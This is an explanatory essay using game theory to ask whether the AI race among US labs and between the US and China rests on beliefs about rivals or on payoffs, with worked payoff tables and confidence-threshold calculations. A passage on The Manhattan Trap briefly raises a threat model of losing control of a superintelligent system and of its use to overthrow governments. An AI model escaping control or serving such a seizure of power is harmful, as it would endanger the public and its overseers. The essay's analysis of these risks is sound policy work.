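# Is the AI race driven by shared beliefs or by economic and military payoffs?

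## What is the disagreement about?

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence before anyone else does. A few American companies lead it, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their competitors include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Meta, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The governments of the United States and China see the outcome as a matter of national power. Racing means building more capable AI faster than one would without rivals. Restraint means slowing or holding back, either alone (unilateral restraint) or together with rivals (mutual restraint).

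In 2026 many of the people running the race said it was going too fast. In June, Anthropic wrote that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (Philstar, 2026). In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing capability gains without halting them. The heads of three rival laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

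The race continued after US AI executives called for a slowdown. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times pointed out in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that their companies were still accelerating on computing power, new models and preparations for share sales. The newspaper has a motive to cast the Americans as insincere, but OpenAI had released a new flagship model earlier that month. Anthropic did delay the training of its newest model at the end of November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Why would people who want a slower race still keep racing?

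One explanation is that each side would hold back if it were confident that its rivals would too, and races because it isn't. Katzke and Futerman make a strong case for this view, as applied to states, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They start from the racers' own premise that artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. Losing control of a system that can defeat the world's armies would be a catastrophe for the country that built it, and a hurried project leaves little time to learn how to control it. Even under control, the system would give the few people who command it the means to overthrow their own government. So the assumption that makes winning attractive also makes the race ruinous for the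 winner, and each state does best if both hold back, but they keep racing because they don't trust each other.

On the opposing view, profits and security stakes make racing the best choice whatever anyone expects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject his conclusion but reconstruct the argument for it. The argument assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field, is feasible soon. It also assumes that whoever alone controls AGI can dominate everyone else, so a nation's safety depends on who that is. AI may also speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows into a large one. Each state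 would then do better to race whether or not its rival does, either to gain an advantage or to avoid being dominated. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that the arc of any emerging technology "bends toward money", and he sees companies racing for market share and investors' cash in a way that only regulation will redirect.

### Four payoffs and four games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difference between these views exact. Take two players, each of whom either races or holds back. A payoff is how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered, and there are four of them:

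- T: the player races while the other holds back
- R: both hold back
- P: both race
- S: the player holds back while the other races

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff. Each player ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and these rankings determine which game they are in. In the table, bold type marks a player's better choice against each of the rival's moves.

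| Game | Rival holds back: hold back (R) | Rival holds back: race (T) | Rival races: hold back (S) | Rival races: race (P) | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | **4** | 1 | **2** | Both race |
| Assurance game | **4** | 3 | 1 | **2** | Both hold back; both race |
| Chicken | 3 | **4** | **2** | 1 | One races and the other holds back |
| Deadlock | 2 | **4** | 1 | **3** | Both race |

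In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back if the rival holds back. The player gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back if the rival races. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. Both players race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this game, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, to represent the case for racing, and they warn against reading anything into the numbers beyond their order. Axios also called the companies' predicament "the classic prisoner's dilemma" in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

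The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that R and T change places. A player whose rival holds back now does better to hold back too, getting 4 instead of 3, while a player whose rival races still does better to race. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one with mutual restraint and one with a race. Even if all players prefer the first, they can stay stuck in the second because each correctly expects the other to race. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) describes the competition between the United States and China this way, using Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. How confident a hunter must be that the others will cooperate before joining the stag hunt depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well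 as their order.

In the game of Chicken, which Babic and Wong illustrate with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, two drivers speed towards a cliff, each hoping that the other will swerve first. The worst result is that neither swerves. AI development would be like this if a race between two players were so likely to end in disaster that each would rather come second. If the rival races, holding back is then better than racing (a payoff of 2 against 1), and if the rival holds back, racing is better (4 against 3). The surer a player is that the rival will race, the stronger its reason to hold back, which is the opposite of the assurance game. The argument "we must race because they will" therefore does not apply in Chicken.

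Racing is the dominant strategy in both a deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma, but in a deadlock both players also prefer the race to mutual restraint. Each round of the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock. A player gets 2.4 for being the only one to choose the unsafe option, 2 if both choose it, 1 if both choose the safe option, and 0.6 for being the only one to choose the safe option. The experimenters also add a risk of disaster that builds up with unsafe play. Once that risk can climb above about 13 percent, two players who always choose the safe option do better over the whole game than two who always choose the unsafe one, though the unsafe option stays tempting in every round.

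A deadlock is easy to overlook because a formula meant for a prisoner's dilemma can describe one instead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security in the arms race as m − ψn, where m is its own AI capability, n is its rival's, and ψ measures the rivalry between them. Pausing lowers m, and so lowers security whatever n is, which makes racing the dominant strategy. Two equally matched countries each get (1 − ψ)m. If ψ is below 1, their security rises as both advance, so they are in a deadlock, where both do better by racing than by pausing together. They face a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ exceeds 1, or if they also weigh a shared risk that the formula omits.

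The statements of 2026 fit more than one of these games. Someone who says that a worldwide slowdown would be good puts R above P, and someone who adds that stopping alone means defeat puts P above S. Both rankings hold in the prisoner's dilemma and in the assurance game. The two games differ only in whether T or R is higher, that is, whether a company that knew its rivals had slowed down would do better to use the opening or to slow down too. Anthropic's June position leaves this open. If the executives are sincere, they are not in a deadlock. The *Global Times* reporters think they are insincere and want to protect their market dominance. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they govern. This is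 a poor test, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a sincere company keeps racing until someone binds its rivals too.

### Beliefs about rivals and beliefs about stakes

The claim that beliefs drive the race can refer to beliefs about rivals, meaning what the other players will do, or beliefs about stakes, meaning how large the prize is and how likely a disaster is. Beliefs about rivals determine a player's best choice in an assurance game, but make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, where racing is best whatever rivals do. Beliefs about stakes matter in every case, because they determine how a player ranks the four outcomes and therefore which game it is in.

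Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, trace this second effect in a model of two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. They set the value of a safe victory at 1, give racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad the states think the catastrophe would be. If closely matched states expect little damage, racing is the only stable outcome. If they expect more, they enter an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. If they expect still more, each prefers to pause even if the other races. Only the states' estimate of the damage changes between these cases, while the technology stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two profit-seeking firms. Both firms' profits rise when they advance equally, so without danger neither would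 want a joint slowdown. The model also includes a possible disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium; at middling risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria; at high risk, only pacing is.

One can therefore consistently hold that the race rests entirely on beliefs and that racing is still dominant, provided those beliefs are about stakes. Politicians tend to mix beliefs about stakes with beliefs about rivals. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is a belief about a rival, and it gives a reason to race in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", which is a belief about stakes and puts S at the bottom of the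 ranking. Neither remark is enough to determine what the United States should do if China did pause.

The same ambiguity appears in the general case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that it assumes, among other things, that some other actor is racing or soon will be. If racing were the best choice whatever others did, its advocates would not need that assumption. Their reliance on it suggests that at least some of them would reconsider if they trusted the other side.

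Chinese commentators also have beliefs about their rivals. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who interpret the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. A country that believes this will not slow down in response.

### Why companies and states may differ

Companies and states may face different payoffs. A company that falls behind loses customers and investors, while a state may fear subjection. Katzke and Futerman, following the realist school of international relations, rank being at an adversary's mercy among the worst possible outcomes. The payoffs from a disaster differ as well. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. They think their results might extend to the United States and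 China.

A government can bind all the companies in its country at once, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes safety among AI companies as a collective action problem, in which many firms would prefer to take less risk but competition pushes them to take more. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes separate steps for companies and countries. Companies in democracies would agree on common limits, though some forms of agreement would need government help because of legal obstacles. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, where the main difficulty is checking that the other side complies.

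The two levels also affect each other. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead over Chinese projects allows. Even if American companies settled all their differences, the contest between states could keep them from slowing down.

The players at either level also don't have to be equals. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind it races for a small chance of overtaking. A table that gives both players the same payoffs leaves out this case.

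### Which remedy fits which game

In an assurance game, inspections, public commitments and reliable information about what rivals are doing can be enough to move the players from one equilibrium to the other. The agreement then holds because neither side gains by breaking it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason of this kind for signing the July statement, saying it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it.

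The same assurance can do harm in a prisoner's dilemma. A player who becomes certain that the rival will hold back can get a 4 by racing instead of a 3 by holding back, so restraint needs enforcement. If the ranks were amounts, and an enforcer fined a player 2 points for racing while the other kept to an agreement, T would fall from 4 to 2, below R at 3. Holding back would then be the best reply to a rival who holds back, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. A government can impose such a penalty on companies. Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes supply it themselves, because the threat of a future race can support restraint in the present, as Fudenberg and Koh show. Chicken needs a similar penalty, because a player there also gains by racing against a restrained rival.

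In a deadlock, neither player wants an agreement, so neither wants one enforced. Only a change in the payoffs helps. Either the prize has to shrink, or the players have to come to believe that a disaster is more likely or would be worse.

If a government mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game and slows down, trusting its rival to do the same, it gets a payoff of 1 and its rival gets 4. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Two governments that would both have kept an agreement go on racing because each has concluded that no agreement could hold.

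## How could expectations alone keep a race going?

Companies and governments are rarely certain what their rivals will do. In an assurance game, each therefore has to judge whether the others are likely enough to hold back that it should too.

### The confidence threshold

Let p be a player's own estimate of the probability that the rival will hold back. If the player holds back, it gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p, which is worth pR + (1 − p)S on average. If it races, it gets pT + (1 − p)P on average. Holding back is better when

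p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

R − T is what a player gains by joining a rival who holds back. P − S is what it loses by being the only one to hold back. Solving for p gives the confidence threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which one's own restraint is the better choice:

(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

The threshold depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their ranking. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, it is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent. Suppose holding back alone is much worse, so that S is −7, and the other payoffs stay the same. The ranking doesn't change, and both players still like mutual restraint best, but the threshold rises to 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent. If each gives the other an 80 percent chance of holding back, restraint is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 7 = 1.8 to each of them, and racing is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. Both therefore race and get 2, although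 mutual restraint would have given each of them 4.

Each player's estimate of 80 percent falls once it has seen the other race. A player who knew the rival's payoffs could predict that the rival would race without waiting to see it, because the rival's confidence of 80 percent is below its threshold of 90 percent. From then on, each player correctly expects the other to race and neither gains by stopping alone, so the race continues even though neither is greedy. Even a government convinced that its rival wants mutual restraint may keep racing, because it may still doubt that the rival trusts it.

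The worse the outcome for a player who holds back alone, the surer that player must be that the other will hold back too. If S, the payoff for holding back alone, is −97, the threshold is 99 percent. A government that believes coming second means subjection may therefore act almost exactly as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its payoffs are those of an assurance game.

Restraint is harder to sustain with more rivals. If four rivals each hold back with probability 90 percent, independently of one another, the chance that all four do so is only 66 percent (0.9^4). If a single racer is enough to spoil restraint, the player must compare that 66 percent with the threshold, and it falls just short even if S is 0, which puts the threshold at 67 percent. For the chance that all four hold back to reach 90 percent, each would have to be more than 97 percent reliable. This calculation is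 somewhat too pessimistic for AI companies, which watch each other and react to the same news. If their choices were perfectly linked, the chance that all four hold back would be 90 percent. A weak company that races alone may also do the others little harm.

### Why well-meaning rivals mistrust each other

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, explained how states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race. No higher authority enforces promises between states, so each looks after its own security, and the steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. In this security dilemma, a state arms because it is afraid, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in reply, and the first state takes the reply as proof that it was right to be afraid.

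Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to show that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm (S), exploiting the other side brings little gain (T), mutual cooperation brings large benefits (R), mutual hostility does great harm (P), and each side expects the other to cooperate (p). The first four conditions concern payoffs, and the last concerns expectations. In a prisoner's dilemma, expectations matter only if the players meet repeatedly, or if the other conditions have shifted the payoffs far enough to turn the game into an assurance game.

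Jervis also argued that a state can protect itself without alarming anyone when defence has the advantage over attack and defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. When neither is true, even a peaceful state has reason to arm early, and its neighbours cannot tell that it is peaceful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to fear that AI is closer to this second case. Some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, though others think that countermeasures would keep up. AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. The same model can write business software and find holes in an enemy's networks, so outsiders learn little about its owner's intentions from knowing that it exists. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) treats the ability to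 tell cooperation from defection as a condition of cooperating. A company that slows down its research earns no trust from rivals who cannot see that it has done so.

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that the mistrust in a security dilemma is often reasonable. In his models, some states would answer restraint with restraint, as in an assurance game, and others would exploit it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. No state knows which kind it is facing. Suppose well-meaning states hold back only if they are at least 90 percent sure their rival will too. A 15 percent chance of facing an exploiter is then enough to start a race. Even if every well-meaning state held back, the chance that a rival holds back would be only 85 percent, so well-meaning states race even when their rival is also well-meaning.

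If some players are more nervous than others, it takes fewer exploiters to make everyone race. Suppose everyone knows that 5 percent of possible rivals race whatever happens, 15 percent hold back only if they are at least 96 percent confident that their rival will too, and the remaining 80 percent need to be 85 percent confident. The nervous 15 percent can be at most 95 percent confident, so they race. That leaves only 80 percent who might hold back. Those players can then be at most 80 percent confident, so they race as well, even though 95 percent of players wanted mutual restraint.

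Kydd also argued that anyone who sees states in conflict should become more inclined to think them untrustworthy, because exploiters always compete and well-meaning states do so only sometimes. If a fifth of rivals are exploiters and the others race half the time, a rival seen racing has a one-third probability of being an exploiter. But this inference weakens as more well-meaning states race. If fear makes all of them race, racing no longer distinguishes them from exploiters, and the probability goes back to one fifth. American officials who treat China's investment in AI as proof of its aims, and Chinese officials who do the same with American investment, may be inferring too much from it. Mistrust can still be correct, and Kydd thought that most Western mistrust of the Soviet Union was.

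### Which expectations survive slight uncertainty?

So far, an expectation of either restraint or a race will sustain itself if both players share it. This doesn't explain why they would settle on one and not the other. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme offered an answer in "Global Games and Equilibrium Selection" (1993). They supposed that each player has only a private estimate of the payoffs, with a small error in it. In many games only one equilibrium then survives, however small the error.

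Suppose a player who holds back gets a payoff of 4 if the rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races. A player who races gets 6 − c if the rival holds back and 4 − c if the rival races, where c is the payoff lost by hurrying. If c is below 2, racing is best whatever the rival does, and if c is above 4, holding back is. In between, the players are in an assurance game, where each does best by matching the other. Holding back is then the better choice only if a player's confidence that the rival will hold back exceeds (4 − c)/2, a threshold that falls from 100 percent to zero as c rises from 2 to 4.

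A player races if they estimate c at just under 2. A player who estimates it at just over 2 knows that the rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, and that a rival with a lower estimate races. The chance that the rival holds back is therefore at most 50 percent, well below the threshold of nearly 100 percent, so this player races too. The same reasoning applies to players with successively higher estimates until the threshold falls to 50 percent, at c = 3. It also works downwards from players who estimate c at above 4 and hold back, and again stops at 3. Players therefore race if their estimate is below 3 and hold back if it is above 3. When c is 2.5, for instance, mutual restraint would give each player 4 and the race gives each of them 1.5, but they race.

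With two players and equal payoffs, restraint survives if the confidence threshold is below 50 percent. Game theorists call the surviving equilibrium risk-dominant, because it consists of the choices that do best against a rival who is equally likely to do either. The first example above, with a threshold of exactly 50 percent, is on the boundary, and the example with S = −7 ends in a race. Restraint is much harder to sustain when four rivals must all hold back. A player at the switching point is equally likely to have any rank among the five estimates, so the chance that all four rivals have higher estimates, and hold back, is one in five. Restraint then survives only if the threshold is below 20 percent.

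Carlsson and van Damme's result counts against the idea that expectations alone keep a race going. In their model, the payoffs determine the players' expectations, so reassurance that doesn't change the payoffs has no effect. But the result depends on each player's estimate of c being private. If everyone sees the same figure for c, and everyone knows that everyone has seen it, both equilibria return and the players could again move to restraint together. AI companies are somewhere between these cases. They read the same published test results, but each knows the abilities and failures of its own unreleased models far better than its rivals do. An independent assessment of the danger, published to all of them at once, could therefore do more to make joint restraint possible than each company discovering the same facts separately.

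### What makes restraint easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield derive the same inequality for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, where cooperating means investing enough in safety. They use it to identify five conditions that favour cooperation. The table applies each condition to the game with the 90 percent threshold (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = −7), changing one payoff at a time by two points.

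| Condition | Meaning | Change | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that others will cooperate | p rises | 90%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | R from 4 to 6 | 75% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | S from −7 to −5 | 87.5% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | T from 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Shared downside | A general race is worse | P from 2 to 0 | 87.5% |

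All four payoff changes together lower the threshold to 50 percent. Individually, the changes to R and T help most because the gap between them was initially so small. Protecting the player who holds back alone could by itself lower the threshold to 50 percent, but the protection would have to be generous, raising S from −7 to 1.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield connect these conditions to law and markets. Liability for accidents makes it less profitable to race while others hold back, and customers who pay more for safe products raise the value of restraint. Close competitors make cooperation harder, because a small lapse by one company can make another lose its place. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to start assisting it. If rivals believed such a promise, the leader could take its time.

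Trust and payoffs also affect each other. When a company shows more trust, its rivals have more reason to trust it in return, and when it visibly withdraws trust, distrust can build in the same way. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield therefore see value in some forgiveness, so that one misread action does not make trust collapse. They also expect repeated dealings to help, because a company has time to build a reputation that it would lose by breaking its commitments. Repetition helps less if AI progress is so rapid that companies effectively compete only once.

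One recommendation from Askell and her co-authors is to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that safety risks can be ignored or that the companies' interests are more opposed than they are. For the sake of argument, they adopt economists' usual assumption that companies care only about profit, but they note that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

### Does talk of a race help to create one?

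Several writers have warned that describing AI development as a race carries its own risks. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of the race narrative, and looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the "AI arms race" narrative creates new dangers. By June 2026, when Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, the idea that this framing could be self-fulfilling had become common among academics and former officials.

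Announcements could keep a race going in two ways. If a country announces that it means to win, its rivals will think it less likely to hold back. An announcement that the winner takes everything makes second place look worse to those who believe it, which raises their confidence threshold. A listener who lowers their estimate of S from 1 to −7 needs 90 percent confidence instead of 50. Donald Trump has made both kinds of announcement. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States will stay ahead of China.

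In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He called China's part in that story a fiction, but in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he also called it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely.

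There is fairly strong evidence, at least in its published plans, that the Chinese government is not racing to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of the country's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan-style project to build it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, notes that China's main blueprint for AI does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention exploring paths to general AI, but cautiously. The state also had not pooled computing power as a crash programme would require. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they are pursuing AGI, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping calling AI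 "a strategic technology" and urging officials to master advanced chips. Xi's words are compatible with a race for industrial strength, which is less alarming than a race for superintelligence.

One objection is that the rhetoric follows incentives and has little force of its own. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces the cold-war framing largely to officials and commentators who see AI's military uses as vital to national security. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves granted in 2018 that the language reflected real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and national plans for leadership. There is also plenty of evidence that people use the story to justify what they already want. Transformer reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions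 in government money. One official later decided that it was a sales pitch. A website financed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a safety-testing bill would let China take the lead. The Biden administration cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, while David Sacks, under Trump, cited it as a reason to sell American technology as widely as possible. Since the same premise was used to support opposite policies, it probably didn't motivate either one.

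A claim made for money can still change what listeners expect. People in Beijing can also read an advertisement written for Californian voters or a budget request written for Congress, and they have no reason to discount it as salesmanship. There is some direct evidence. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Transformer reports the remark from an American researcher who was there. But it is one remark, and the larger pattern is evidence against such an effect so far. By the critics' own account, American companies and officials had been talking about a race with China since 2017, and nine years later China was still not racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues therefore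 describe a future danger, saying that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

If China is not racing, the American belief that it is racing is a mistake that evidence could correct while there is still time. The trap in the assurance game is different, because each side correctly expects the other to race, and better information about the rival changes nothing unless both sides move together. Until the mistake is corrected, the United States will overlook a drawback of racing. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, notes that a crash programme for strategic dominance may look worthwhile until one allows for the rival's reaction to it. An American government that believes China is already racing expects no such reaction.

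The belief may also matter more in Washington than in Beijing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that the race to AGI is between American companies, with Chinese AGI as the justification. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic would compete even without fear of China, because each would still worry about the other. But that fear gives them and their investors an argument against regulation that could slow all of them at once.

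## When does racing pay whatever the others do?

Racing is a dominant strategy if it beats holding back both against a rival who races (P above S) and against a rival who holds back (T above R). Advocates of racing usually argue for the first condition by describing how bad it would be to come second. But P is also above S in an assurance game, where racing is not dominant, so they also need to show that a company or government would keep racing even if it knew its rivals had stopped. Economists and security researchers have built models that bear on this question, and their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about the danger.

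### How competition wears down safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI is safe. A winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, which gives every team a payoff of 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − h if another team does, where h is its hostility to the other teams. When h is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

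Taking less care makes a team more likely to win but makes winning worth less. If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the two effects balance at a care level of k/(nh), up to a maximum of 1. The number of teams is n, their hostility is h (1 when they are fully hostile), and the range over which skill varies is k. When k is large, skill affects the result more than cutting corners does. If k is 1, two fully hostile teams each choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. If k is 2, two teams take full care, however hostile they are.

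*Racing to the precipice* found, surprisingly, that the danger grows as the teams learn more about each other. If they can see each other's skill, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, because a more careful leader would tempt the second team to overtake by cutting corners. A leader who is barely ahead therefore takes almost no care. For two fully hostile teams, seeing each other's skill raises the average risk from 50 to 67 percent when k is 1, and from zero to 42 percent when k is 2.

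Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar result for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger fraction into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. They also found that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, presumably because a rival's AGI would expose them to the same danger without the profits.

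These models explain why rivalry makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot stay out of it. One of them always builds the AI, and they choose only how carefully to do it. A model can show whether the teams could all agree to stop only if stopping is one of their options.

### One set of payoffs, four games

The next example is an illustration with invented numbers, built much like the model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong. Two rivals each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. Winning the race safely is worth 10, coming second is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −90 to both. The risk of disaster is d if one side races and e if both do. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race without a disaster is worth 0 on average. The four payoffs are:

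- T = 10(1 − d) − 90d = 10 − 100d
- R = 0
- P = −90e
- S = −10(1 − d) − 90d = −10 − 80d

| Risk if one races (d) | Risk if both race (e) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Assurance game |
| 5% | 30% | 5 | 0 | −27 | −14 | Chicken |
| 20% | 50% | −10 | 0 | −45 | −26 | Holding back is dominant |

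The values of victory, defeat and disaster are the same in every row, and only the risk of disaster changes. When that risk is 5 percent whether one player races or both do, a player gains 5 by racing if the rival holds back, and loses less by racing than by holding back if the rival races. Both therefore race and get −4.5 instead of 0. When the risk is 20 percent, a player who races alone loses 10, and one who holds back while the rival races loses 8 more than by racing too. Each player therefore holds back if at least 44 percent confident that the other will, since 8/(8 + 10) = 0.44. In the third row, one racer is fairly safe but two are not, so each player wants to be the only one racing. In the fourth row, both players stop without any agreement, because stopping is better for each of them even if the other races.

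T falls below R when d passes 10 percent, the point where 10 − 100d is zero. More generally, if winning is worth W and a disaster is a loss of D, T falls below R when d passes W/(W + D), the same threshold as in the LessWrong post. If a player thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, they should want to stop alongside a restrained rival once the risk passes 10 percent. If they think it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The loss from coming second is not in the formula because a player who races against a restrained rival does not come second.

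The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that an agreement to stop could not hold unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". In this model the switch comes at 50 percent only if a disaster is no worse than a victory is good. Ash mainly worried that a rival might build the technology in secret, but that risk affects only how confident a player has to be. If the loss from coming second is 50 instead of 10, the threshold in the second row rises from 44 to 71 percent.

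Even a risk above 10 percent may not be enough to stop the race. When d and e are equal, the confidence threshold is (1 − d)/(9d), which falls below 50 percent only when the risk exceeds about 18 percent. At lower risks, mutual restraint fails the test of slight uncertainty that Carlsson and van Damme proposed. Two governments that both put the risk at 15 percent would prefer to stop together, but each would need to be 63 percent sure that the other would stop, and they would probably race.

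The game becomes a deadlock if the loser shares in the benefits. Suppose that coming second means a loss of only 4. A race without a disaster is then worth 3 on average, so both players prefer racing to mutual restraint if the risk of disaster is below about 3 percent.

### Does a second racer add to the danger?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets A, while the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which stands for catastrophic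 risk, so the second country to accelerate adds nothing to the danger.

Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and lowers it by c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which here is an assurance game. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent, so the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20. When c is 10, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 70, 60, 50 and 30, a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, they are 50, 60, 30 and 10, an assurance game. The confidence threshold in this model is the gain divided by c, which is 20/30, or 67 percent, when c is 30.

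Once a rival accelerates, a country bears the cost c whether or not it accelerates too. This is why Abraham and colleagues found that a country always wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. They dismissed Chicken as unrealistic because, when A is larger than B, it requires both the slower country to be likelier to reach AGI first and c to be a benefit instead of a cost. But they also listed the fixed cost as an assumption that later work might change. The last two rows of the table above show what happens when a second racer makes the danger much worse.

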